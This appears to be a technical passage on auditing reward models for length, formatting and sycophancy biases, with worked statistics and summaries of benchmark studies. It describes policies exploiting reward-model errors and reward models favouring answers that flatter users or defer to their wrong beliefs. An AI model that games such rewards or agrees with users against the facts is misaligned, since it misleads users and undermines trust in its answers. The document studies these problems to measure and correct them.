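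If the correct answers in a benchmark are also longer or better formatted, a reward model can pass by rewarding length or formatting, which a policy will then exploit. Comparing each correct answer with several wrong ones makes lucky passes rarer. A reward model that scores answers at random will rank a correct answer above one wrong answer half the time, but above all of nine wrong answers only one time in ten. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* describes a benchmark that compares one correct solution with several wrong ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while those of the original RewardBench correlated only weakly. The answers should also come from varied sources, because a policy's writing changes during training and a reward model tested on only one style may fail on another.

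Kim and colleagues also found that benchmark designs that correlated extremely well with the degree of overoptimisation were worse at predicting some measures of the policy's performance. Low reward variance may be one reason. A reward model that barely moves the policy gives it little chance to exploit errors, so there is little overoptimisation, but the policy doesn't improve much either. Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the degree of overoptimisation as a useful tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal.

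## Measuring whether the reward model favours length

Even if training is forecast to lengthen a policy's answers, the reward model may not favour length itself. Longer answers may score higher because they contain more of what people asked for, or because they tend to have headings, examples or other features that raise the score. The easiest tests for separating these explanations need only scores and token counts, but they rule out very little. The most informative tests compare answers that differ in length and as little else as possible.

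### Correlations across prompts and within them

The weakest measure is the correlation of reward with length over all the answers in the audit distribution, whatever their prompts. Suppose that a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 100, 150 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 |
| B | 500, 550, 600 | 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 |

The correlation between length and reward is 0.97 across all six answers but −1 within each prompt, where every extra 50 tokens lowers the reward by 0.1. The pooled correlation is positive because the prompt with longer answers also has higher rewards. The two prompts differ by 450 tokens in average length and 2.0 in average reward, which adds 225 to the covariance, while variation within prompts subtracts only 3.3.

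Best-of-3 sampling would keep the shortest answer to each prompt, which is 50 tokens long for prompt A and 500 for prompt B. A tester who looked only at the pooled correlation would expect it to keep the longest. The gap of 2.0 between the prompts may also be meaningless, because training a reward model doesn't make its scores comparable across prompts.

Real reward models show the same discrepancy in a milder form. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval. The pooled correlations averaged 0.32 in absolute value, and the within-prompt correlations only 0.10. A published correction for length bias cut the pooled average to 0.04, but the within-prompt average was 0.12 afterwards, so a tester who checked only the pooled figure would have concluded that the correction worked.

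The within-prompt length correlation is easy to estimate precisely. With 64 answers, the correlation for a single prompt has a standard error of about 0.13, but the standard error of the average over 512 prompts is below 0.01. The average may be close to zero even when reward depends on length, if reward rises with length on half of the prompts and falls on the other half. The tester should therefore also calculate the average separately for different kinds of request.

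A positive within-prompt correlation is not proof of bias either, because the longer of two answers to the same prompt may be better. If the tester has quality ratings, a partial correlation removes the part that quality explains:

partial correlation = (r_LR − r_LQ · r_RQ) / √[(1 − r_LQ²)(1 − r_RQ²)]

Suppose that quality correlates 0.3 with length and 0.6 with reward, and that length has no effect of its own on reward. Length and reward will then correlate 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and their partial correlation, controlling for quality, will be zero. But if the quality ratings come from a single person with a reliability of 0.48, both correlations with quality shrink and the partial correlation rises to about 0.1. Noisy ratings can therefore make an unbiased reward model look biased towards length.

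### A length-only baseline, and votes that the shorter answer won

A tester who measures pairwise accuracy should also measure the accuracy of a baseline that uses only length. Frick and colleagues included one in PPE, called NaiveVerbosityModel. It agreed with users' votes 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the 13 trained reward models, one of which has 340 billion parameters. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. Length alone accounts for more than half the gap between chance and the best score, so an accuracy of 60% on these votes is little evidence that a reward model measures anything else.

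The baseline does much worse when a program checks the answers. Its accuracy was between 48% and 52% on four of PPE's five sets of checkable prompts and 31% on the fifth, a set of short programming problems where the shorter program was usually the correct one. On users' votes about code, it reached 61.4%. The gap between the two code results doesn't prove that the users were wrong, because they compared different language models on their own requests, whereas the programming set compares several attempts by one model at the same exercise. But it does mean that favouring length can help a reward model on one criterion and hurt it badly on another, so the tester should run the baseline on every criterion and domain.

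Splitting the votes by whether the shorter answer won is more revealing. PPE reports accuracy on the votes that the shorter answer won. The table's estimates for the remaining votes assume that the shorter answer won 40% of the time, roughly what the baseline's overall accuracy implies.

| Reward model | All votes | Shorter answer won | Longer answer won (estimate) | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
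| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 74% | 65% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% | 79% | 59% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 57% | 60% |
| Length-only baseline | 59.8% | 6.1% | 96% | 51% |

In the last column, a preference for length no longer helps, so the baseline drops to about chance. It still gets a few of the shorter winners right, perhaps because PPE measured length in two different ways. Starling-RM-34B beats Nemotron by nearly four points on all votes but has no advantage when both kinds of vote count equally.

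A gap between the two kinds of vote is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the reward model overvalues length. If longer answers win 60% of the time because they are often better, a reward model that can't otherwise decide between two answers should pick the longer one. Only a reward model that is always right is guaranteed to have no gap.

High accuracy on votes that the shorter answer won does not guarantee a good policy. Nemotron had the highest accuracy on these votes, but the policy trained on its choices finished last of the nine that Frick and colleagues tested with users. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on these votes correlated at −0.36 with the policies' Arena scores. The 95% interval runs from −0.82 to 0.40, so there may be no relation. The users who voted may themselves have favoured longer answers.

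### Pairs with controlled style

People vote on answers whose lengths have not been controlled. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses pairs of answers in which length and correctness can be varied separately. For chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with a factual error, both detailed and formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then produced a plain-text version of each answer and a short summary of the plain-text version.

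In one published example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct answer, which attributes the paradox to quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. When the wrong answer continued with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

Each prompt has correct answers in three styles and wrong answers in three styles, which makes nine comparisons. Easy accuracy is the average over comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, Normal accuracy is the average over those in which the styles match, and Hard accuracy is the average over those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a reward model that relies on length or Markdown does well on Easy and poorly on Hard.

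The three figures allow a rough estimate of how much style counts relative to correctness. If differences between scores are normally distributed, each accuracy corresponds to a z-value, the number of standard deviations by which the average difference favours the correct answer. An accuracy of 50% has a z-value of 0 and one of 84% has a z-value of 1. The relative weight of style is then

[z(Easy) − z(Hard)] / [2 · z(Normal)]

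For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall average, the z-values are 1.23, −0.09 and 0.67, which gives 0.99, so a more elaborate style raised this model's scores about as much as correctness did.

| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Weight of style relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 1.67 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.99 |
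| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.64 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −0.35 |

These weights average over chat, code, mathematics and safety, which behave differently. They also combine length with formatting. A tester interested in length alone should use the comparisons between summaries and detailed plain text, and leave out those with Markdown.

The summaries are a weakness of the design because they remove content as well as words. In chat, a correct summary averages 40 tokens, and the detailed wrong answer it is compared with averages 406. Some readers might reasonably prefer ten times as much information with one error. This defence of the longer answer is weaker for code, where summaries average about 500 tokens and detailed plain-text answers about 620. Skywork's Hard accuracy was only 30.7% on code and 28.4% on mathematics.

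Liu and colleagues also compared RM-Bench scores with the results of PPO and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The p-value is consistent with a sample of about twelve points, but these come from only four reward models, each measured on three kinds of task, so the real uncertainty is greater than the p-value indicates.

### Rewriting an answer to change its length

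The most direct test is to change an answer's length, keep everything else the same, and score it again. Language models make these edits easy, but they rarely change only the length. When asked to lengthen an answer, they also correct its spelling and tidy its layout, and those changes alone may raise the score.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. If the original is short, the tester has a language model lengthen it and then shorten the result. The estimates with one and two rewrites are

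- one rewrite: score of the lengthened answer − score of the original
- two rewrites: score of the lengthened answer − score of the lengthened answer after shortening

The tester uses the language model to rewrite each answer twice, then compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the model, so improvements that it makes every time cancel out. If the original is long, the tester shortens it first and then lengthens the shortened version.

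One of the published examples, a hastily typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives, scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and its shortened version of that scored 0.163. With one rewrite, the estimated effect of length is the difference between the original and the longer version, 0.040. With two, it is the difference between the rewrites, about 0.010, and the other 0.029 or so is attributed to GPT-4o's tidying. Across the eight randomly chosen examples in the same set, the average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight examples are too few to distinguish 0.002 from zero.

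Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected the score, which should be about zero. GPT-4o corrected the errors whenever it rewrote a review, so the estimate with one rewrite wrongly showed a penalty for vowels, and the penalty grew with the number of errors. The estimate with two rewrites stayed near zero. The method also correctly found almost no effect of length on a classifier that only labels reviews as positive or negative.

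When applied to leading reward models of the time, RATE gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that flawed measurement may explain much of the reported length bias. This is plausible, since the simple comparison pools different prompts and so has the same problems as a pooled correlation.

But their correction makes two assumptions. The language model's unintended changes must be the same whether it lengthens or shortens a text, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of length without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful when the feature is length. The model may correct typing errors equally in both directions, but lengthening tends to add claims and examples, some of them wrong, while shortening removes them.

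The second rewrite may also fail to restore the original length. In the example about solid-state drives, the first list item is still longer after the second rewrite than it was in the original. If the two rewritten versions differ less in length than the tester intended, the estimate will be too small. The tester should record the actual lengths and report the effect per 100 tokens.

It also helps to specify what the extra words should add. A reward model should give a higher score when a rewrite adds a missing step, but never when it only adds padding by restating a point the answer has already made. If the instruction is "make it longer, but change nothing else", the language model may add either, so the result averages the two effects in unknown proportions. Separate rewrites for padding and for added detail cost little more. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 reviews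 rewritten twice.

The within-prompt correlation would still be needed with a perfect rewriting test, because a policy's answers can also get longer when longer answers tend to have some other feature that raises the score.

### A matched test on mathematics answers

An answer to a mathematics problem can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. Fein and colleagues took questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used a small Llama model to produce three answers to each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one averaging 477. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. A reward model that judges correctness should do this equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

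The table shows the results alongside the same reward models' correlations between reward and length. The pooled correlations are rank correlations over answers from RewardBench 2, while the within-prompt correlations use new answers to AlpacaEval and GSM8K prompts.

| Reward model | Pooled correlation | Within prompts, AlpacaEval | Within prompts, GSM8K | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer |
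|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, has the usual bias towards longer answers. It did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it chose the right answer 84% of the time when that answer was much longer. The four newer models are biased against length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, but this produced a penalty for verbosity large enough to make the models choose more wrong answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the wrong answer in 19% of pairs when the correct one was concise and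 in 44% when it was verbose. None of the four chose wrong answers more often than right ones.

The verbose answers were rewritten only once, so the objection behind RATE applies here too. The small Llama model may have introduced mistakes into its longer explanations, and a reward model would be right to mark those down. Such mistakes probably explain only part of the drop. Fein and colleagues identified a direction in each reward model's activations that distinguishes verbose from concise answers. When they removed it, three of the four newer models regained about three quarters of the accuracy they had lost. Rewriting the incorrect answers at the same length would be a useful control.

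The correlations would not have revealed the penalty. AllenAI-Llama-8B's pooled correlation is clearly positive, so a developer who trusted it might have tried to make the reward model harsher on long answers, which would have increased the penalty. Its within-prompt correlation on GSM8K is almost zero. One possible reason is that ordinarily sampled answers vary less in length than the rewrites do, and the penalty may apply only to unusually long answers. Training can push a policy's answers well beyond their original lengths, so the tester should include answers much longer and much shorter than the reference policy normally writes.

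### How much length should count

All these measures need a target, and zero correlation is the tempting one because it requires no human judgement. It is wrong whenever people have good reason to prefer more detail. Suppose that quality and length have a within-prompt correlation of ρ, and that a perfect reward model then loses everything in its scores that correlates with length. If both are normally distributed, its pairwise accuracy falls from 100% to

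1 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This accuracy is 90% for ρ = 0.3 and 80% for ρ = 0.6. Requiring zero correlation with length therefore makes a reward model noticeably less accurate, even if people's legitimate preference for longer answers is modest.

Fein and colleagues reject overall neutrality for this reason. They ask that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. This combines two requirements, one more convincing than the other. The first is that a right answer should score higher than a wrong one whatever their lengths, which is hard to dispute, at least where the error matters. The second, stricter requirement is that equally correct answers of different lengths should get equal scores, which treats correctness as the whole of quality. The number 42 and a worked solution that arrives at 42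 are equally correct, but a student who wants to learn the method needs the worked solution. Many requests, such as one for advice on a difficult conversation, have no checkable answer, so the stricter requirement gives no guidance on them.

A target that depends on the request handles these cases better. The answer should be as long as the request calls for, whether the user wants one sentence or every step. A tester can check this easily by taking a concise and a detailed answer to the same question, both correct, and having the reward model score them under two versions of the prompt, one asking for brevity and one for a full explanation. The concise answer should score higher under the first version and the detailed answer under the second. A reward model that always prefers the same answer is not responding to what the user asked for, even if its average preference for length across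 all prompts is zero.

Most prompts don't mention length, and for those the only standard is what people choose. The tester can collect human choices between concise and detailed answers to such prompts and, for each kind of request, compare how often people choose the detailed answer with how often the reward model scores it higher. If people choose the detailed answer to how-to questions 65% of the time and the reward model scores it higher 90% of the time, the model gives too much weight to length on those questions. Some difference is expected even without bias, because annotators' choices are noisier than a reward model's scores, so large gaps and reversals matter more than small gaps.

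People's choices may themselves be biased, for instance if annotators mistake length for effort, and matching those choices would then build the bias into the target. To reduce this risk, evaluators can require that padding never raise the score, even if some annotators are impressed by it. They can also make sure annotators read both answers closely enough to use them before choosing, for instance by having them answer a question about the content.

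A reasonable target is a reward model that scores correct answers above incorrect ones whatever their lengths, gives no extra score for padding, changes its ranking when the prompt explicitly asks for brevity or detail, and otherwise favours length about as much as careful readers do. Checking this takes more work than computing a single correlation, and some of it requires new human judgements.

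### Controlling the criterion for length

The same problem affects the judgements that serve as the criterion in the predictive check. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjusted an automatic evaluation for length without collecting any new data. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model compares a language model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The adjustment estimates what the win rate would have been if the two sets of answers had been equally long. It fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

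P(win) = logistic[model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term reflects how good the evaluated model is overall, and the instruction term reflects how hard each instruction is for the baseline. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how much length influenced the judge. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long matters less than going from short to long. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

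Suppose a model's own term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the sum is 0.21 and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. With equal lengths the sum would be −0.4 and the chance 40%, so the model is predicted to win only because its answer is longer.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking language models for concise or detailed answers. Before the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when it was concise to 64.3% when it was verbose. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since concise answers can leave out useful information. The method also limits how large φ can become, to stop developers from gaming the adjustment by truncating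 the answers on which their model does badly.

The adjustment also improved AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena (p = 0.07), but users' votes depend on length too, so this agreement can't show that the adjustment removed all of the bias. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same kind of control to the votes, and accounting for length and Markdown changed the ranking. LMSYS attributed GPT-4o-mini's high rank and Claude's low rank partly to style.

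Such adjustments have two weaknesses as a criterion. First, if an answer wins because it includes steps that a shorter one omits, the regression will attribute at least part of the win to length and remove that part. Arena acknowledges this kind of problem with *sentiment control*, its later extension of the method to how positive an answer sounds. The analysis is observational, and positive answers may simply tend to be better. Second, the adjustment is an average over many prompts. Fein and colleagues point out that it need not hold when a reward model chooses among answers to a single prompt, where the effect of length may be quite different.

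It is therefore safer to run the predictive check twice, once against the raw judgements and once against the length-controlled ones. The raw judgements include everything a policy gained through length, and the controlled ones include almost none of it, so a fair assessment usually lies somewhere between. If a reward model forecasts the raw results well but the controlled ones badly, it was mostly predicting the effect of length. If it forecasts both well, the forecast holds however much of the preference for length is legitimate.

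## Separating sycophancy, repetition and other confounds from quality

A reward model can favour long answers and still show no correlation between length and reward if it also favours a feature that is more common in short answers. Agreement with the user is a likely example, since an answer that disagrees usually has to explain why.

Suppose that reward, length and agreement all have a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt. One extra unit of length raises the reward by 0.3, one extra unit of agreement raises it by 0.6, and length and agreement correlate at −0.5. The slope of reward on length alone is then

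0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0

A tester who measured only length would find no length bias, even though padding an answer by one standard deviation would still raise its score by 0.3. Measuring only agreement gives a slope of 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.45, which understates the agreement bias of 0.6 by a quarter.

### A joint regression within prompts

To recover both effects, the tester can estimate them together:

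reward = prompt constant + b_length · length + b_agreement · agreement + error

The prompt constant absorbs whatever all the answers to a prompt have in common, including the arbitrary level of the scores. In practice, the tester subtracts each prompt's averages from the rewards and the features, then runs an ordinary regression. With two standardised features, the solution for length is

b_length = (s_length − ρ · s_agreement) / (1 − ρ²)

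where s_length and s_agreement are the slopes on each feature alone and ρ is the correlation between the features. In the example, this gives (0 + 0.5 × 0.45)/0.75 = 0.3. The same formula with the features swapped gives 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 for agreement.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define these coefficients for any number of features and call them the reward's linear reliance. They stress that linear reliance depends on the audit distribution and the list of features as well as on the reward model. In the example, if a trained policy wrote answers in which length and agreement no longer correlated, the slope from regressing reward on length alone would rise from 0 to 0.3. The joint coefficients would stay the same, but only because the example assumes that the effects are linear and additive. In a real reward model, the joint coefficients could change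 too.

The regression can't reliably separate the effects of two features that are almost perfectly correlated, whether positively or negatively. The usual warning sign is a high variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features predict. With 200 answers to a single prompt and a correlation of −0.5, the factor is 1.33 and the standard error of the length coefficient is about 0.07, so an effect of 0.3 is easy to detect. If the correlation is −0.95, the factor is 10.3 and the standard error is about 0.21, which is too large to distinguish the same effect from zero.

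A common rule is to drop any feature whose variance inflation factor exceeds 5. This makes the other coefficients more stable, but they then absorb the effect of the dropped feature. If the tester drops agreement from the example, the coefficient for length goes back to zero. A better remedy is to write answers in which length and agreement vary independently.

Unmeasured features cause the same problem without any warning sign. Omitting a feature shifts the length coefficient by the feature's effect on reward multiplied by how much the feature rises with length, other things equal. If each unit of quality raises the reward by 0.5 and quality rises by 0.2 for each unit of length, leaving quality out makes the length coefficient 0.1 too high. The regression therefore needs a quality rating, and even then its list of features will be incomplete. Few testers would think to include word frequency,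 for example. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models scored individual words as answers. All ten gave higher scores to more common English words when the prompt asked for the best thing, and seven did when it asked for the worst thing.

### How length and agreement go together in practice

Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and agreement in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the poster. After controlling for the prompt and the model that wrote the answer, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). Yes-or-no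 verdicts, which the researchers elicited separately, had no reliable link with length.

In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, judges tended to rate longer answers as more sycophantic, with a rank correlation of 0.18 over 1,200 answers. The correlation was 0.55 for prompts in which the user claimed authority and −0.16 for prompts in which the user sought praise, where the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive. The judges may have been biased towards giving longer answers higher sycophancy scores, but the negative correlation suggests that this doesn't fully explain the results. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which examined the length of a model's reasoning rather than its answer, found no consistent relation between length and sycophancy.

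These results don't establish a general rule for whether a length bias will hide or exaggerate a bias towards agreement, so the tester has to measure the correlation between length and agreement on the audit distribution, separately for each kind of request. This correlation also matters when correcting length bias, because a length penalty may push a policy towards whatever short answers tend to contain.

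### Changing the user's view and keeping the answer

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief, a definition that suits factual questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also tests for agreement with the user's opinions and for social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image at the expense of good advice. Neither behaviour can be checked against a correct answer.

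The cleanest test for sycophancy in a reward model keeps the answers fixed and changes only the user's stated view. Scores are not comparable across prompts, so the tester should score the same two answers under each view and compare the gaps between their scores. The scores below are invented.

| User's message | Score of "No, 51 is 3 × 17" | Score of "Yes, 51 is prime" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
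| Is 51 prime? | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| I think 51 is prime. Is it? | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| I don't think 51 is prime. Is it? | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The wrong view moves the gap by 1.9 points towards the wrong answer, enough to reverse the reward model's choice, while the right view moves it by 0.9 points towards the right answer. The answers are identical in every row, so their length, formatting and vocabulary can't explain the shift, which makes the test much easier to interpret than a correlation between reward and agreement.

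A further row could attribute the wrong view to a source other than the user, such as a website or a colleague. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that language models adopt wrong answers from other sources as well as from users, and do so more often when the prompt describes the source as accurate. When the user and another source backed different wrong answers, the models gave the other source's answer more often. If a reward model does the same, it gives too much weight to any claim in the prompt, not only the user's. A policy trained on its scores could still become sycophantic, but the remedy might be different, because training data that only discourages agreement with users would not address the whole cause.

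On questions of opinion, the tester can reverse the user's stated position and check whether the reward model's choice reverses too. An answer can be polite or admit uncertainty without endorsing the user's view, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately.

### Agreeing with a right user and with a wrong one

Much of this work builds on a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they tested five AI assistants on free-form writing tasks and looked for answers that matched the user's views, gave way to the user on matters of fact or copied the user's mistakes. Fein and colleagues cite the study for the finding that preference models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a later result by Shapira and Benade that RLHF can increase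 or reduce sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparison data.

Fein and colleagues repeated the test on the five reward models whose length bias they had measured. They added a suggested answer, right or wrong, to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest without a suggestion from the user, because on other questions favouring the user's answer might have been a reasonable response to uncertainty.

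| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 62% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 64% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 79% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 60% |

The last column, which is not in the study, shows why the two rates need separate reporting. DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-8B have almost the same average agreement, but DeBERTa agrees with users about as often when they are wrong as when they are right, while Skywork-Qwen-8B agrees four times as often when they are right as when they are wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never contradicts a user who is right, but in more than half of the cases where the user is wrong, it switches away from an answer it had got right.

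DeBERTa had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, so a correct suggestion should have left its accuracy at or near 100%. Accuracy instead fell to 60.2%, which suggests that adding almost any sentence to the prompt disrupts its choices. Some of its apparent deference to users who suggest wrong answers may have the same cause. A control prompt with an irrelevant remark in place of the suggestion would show how much of it does.

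The five reward models were also tested on different questions, because the questions were filtered separately for each model. A weak reward model will have passed some of its questions by luck and may fail them when the prompt changes. The comparison between a strong model and a weak one is therefore less exact than one might infer from the paper's margins of error, which are all below one percentage point.

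Removing a single direction from the reward models' activations reduced length bias, but Fein and colleagues could not use the same method to reduce agreement with wrong users without also losing useful agreement or causing some other harm. They attribute this to overlap between the signal for agreeing with the user and signals that the reward model needs.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from a rubric, which made its weight on sycophancy visible. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria, of which 89 varied enough to use. Three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored candidate answers on these criteria and then ranked the same answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers regressed the rankings on the scores to get a weight for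 each criterion.

To score sycophancy, the grader compared an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and judged whether the substance had changed. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings therefore rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution explicitly discourages it, and nobody would have noticed this from reading the rankings. However, with 89 overlapping criteria, a single weight may be unstable, as in any regression with closely related features.

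The team then trained each language model on the candidate answers that scored highest under various penalties for sycophancy. They measured the result with a task from Sharma and colleagues, in which a model rates the same text on a five-point scale after the user says they like it or dislike it. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. The reduction also appeared for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. This shows that the grader could recognise sycophancy, but it doesn't confirm the fitted weights, because the reduction also appeared in GPT-OSS, whose weight was negative from the start.

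A tester can apply the same design to an ordinary reward model by having it score two fixed reviews of a poem, one favourable and one critical, under two prompts. The user claims to like the poem in one prompt and to dislike it in the other. Without bias, the gap between the two reviews' scores would be the same under both prompts.

### Comparing reward models with people on controlled pairs

An answer can also flatter a user who has stated no view that could be right or wrong. To test for this, the tester has to edit the answer and needs human judgements to decide how much the edit should matter. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three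 people judged each of 100 pairs and the majority decided.

The paper reports each reward model's skew and miscalibration rate. Skew is how often the model prefers the version of a response with more of a feature, such as jargon. The miscalibration rate is how often its choice differs from the human majority on the same pair. A high skew doesn't prove bias, because people may share the preference. Four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs because people usually chose the list too. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

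On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, or slightly less often, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Two judges who each picked the flattering version half the time, independently, would disagree on 50%, so the reward models matched people's choices on individual pairs only a little better than chance. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human votes, since each pair had only three.

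Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If a tester measured accuracy by agreement with such a judge, a reward model that did not favor sycophancy would look less accurate than one that did.

Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues say the features were nearly three times more predictive of the reward models' choices than of people's. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because it means that people were on average slightly less likely to choose responses with these features, while the reward model was more likely to choose them. The averages combine features as different as lists and vagueness, so a tester should look at each feature separately.

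The preference data explain part of this. In 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time. They preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance compared with how strongly the reward models later favoured jargon.

Another test adds a fixed phrase to the beginning of some answers and measures how much pairwise accuracy falls. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added a sycophantic prefix to preferred and dispreferred answers with a probability of 0.3. If the additions are independent, only the preferred answer has the prefix in 21% of pairs, and only the dispreferred answer has it in another 21%. A reward model that scores answers higher when they have the prefix will gain accuracy on the first group and lose it on the second. These changes can mostly cancel out in the overall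 figure, but reporting accuracy separately for each group makes them visible.

### Regressions on existing preference data

Edited pairs cover only features that someone thought to edit. A regression on existing preference data can cover many more, but with weaker control. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used this approach on 160,800 pairs of conversations from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach, and the researchers called the other 17 spoiler features. They then regressed a reward model's scores on the features, with a constant for each pair. Because each pair has only two answers, this is equivalent to regressing the difference in score on the differences in features.

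The researchers compared two DeBERTa reward models, one trained on this dataset as well as others and one trained only on the others. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 without the dataset and 2.09 with it, where scores ranged from about −8.5 to 6.2. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the dataset therefore taught the reward model much of what it should learn, but the model still scored more eloquent responses higher when helpfulness and harmlessness were equal.

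A language model also reworded 1% of the pairs without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive an answer sounded were the only significant cause. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

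These coefficients depend on labels from GPT-4 Turbo, which labeled 73% of pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. If the labels miss real differences in quality, the eloquence coefficient may reflect those differences. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when another language model assigned them. A tester who copies the method should have people label a sample and check that the main coefficients hold with those labels.

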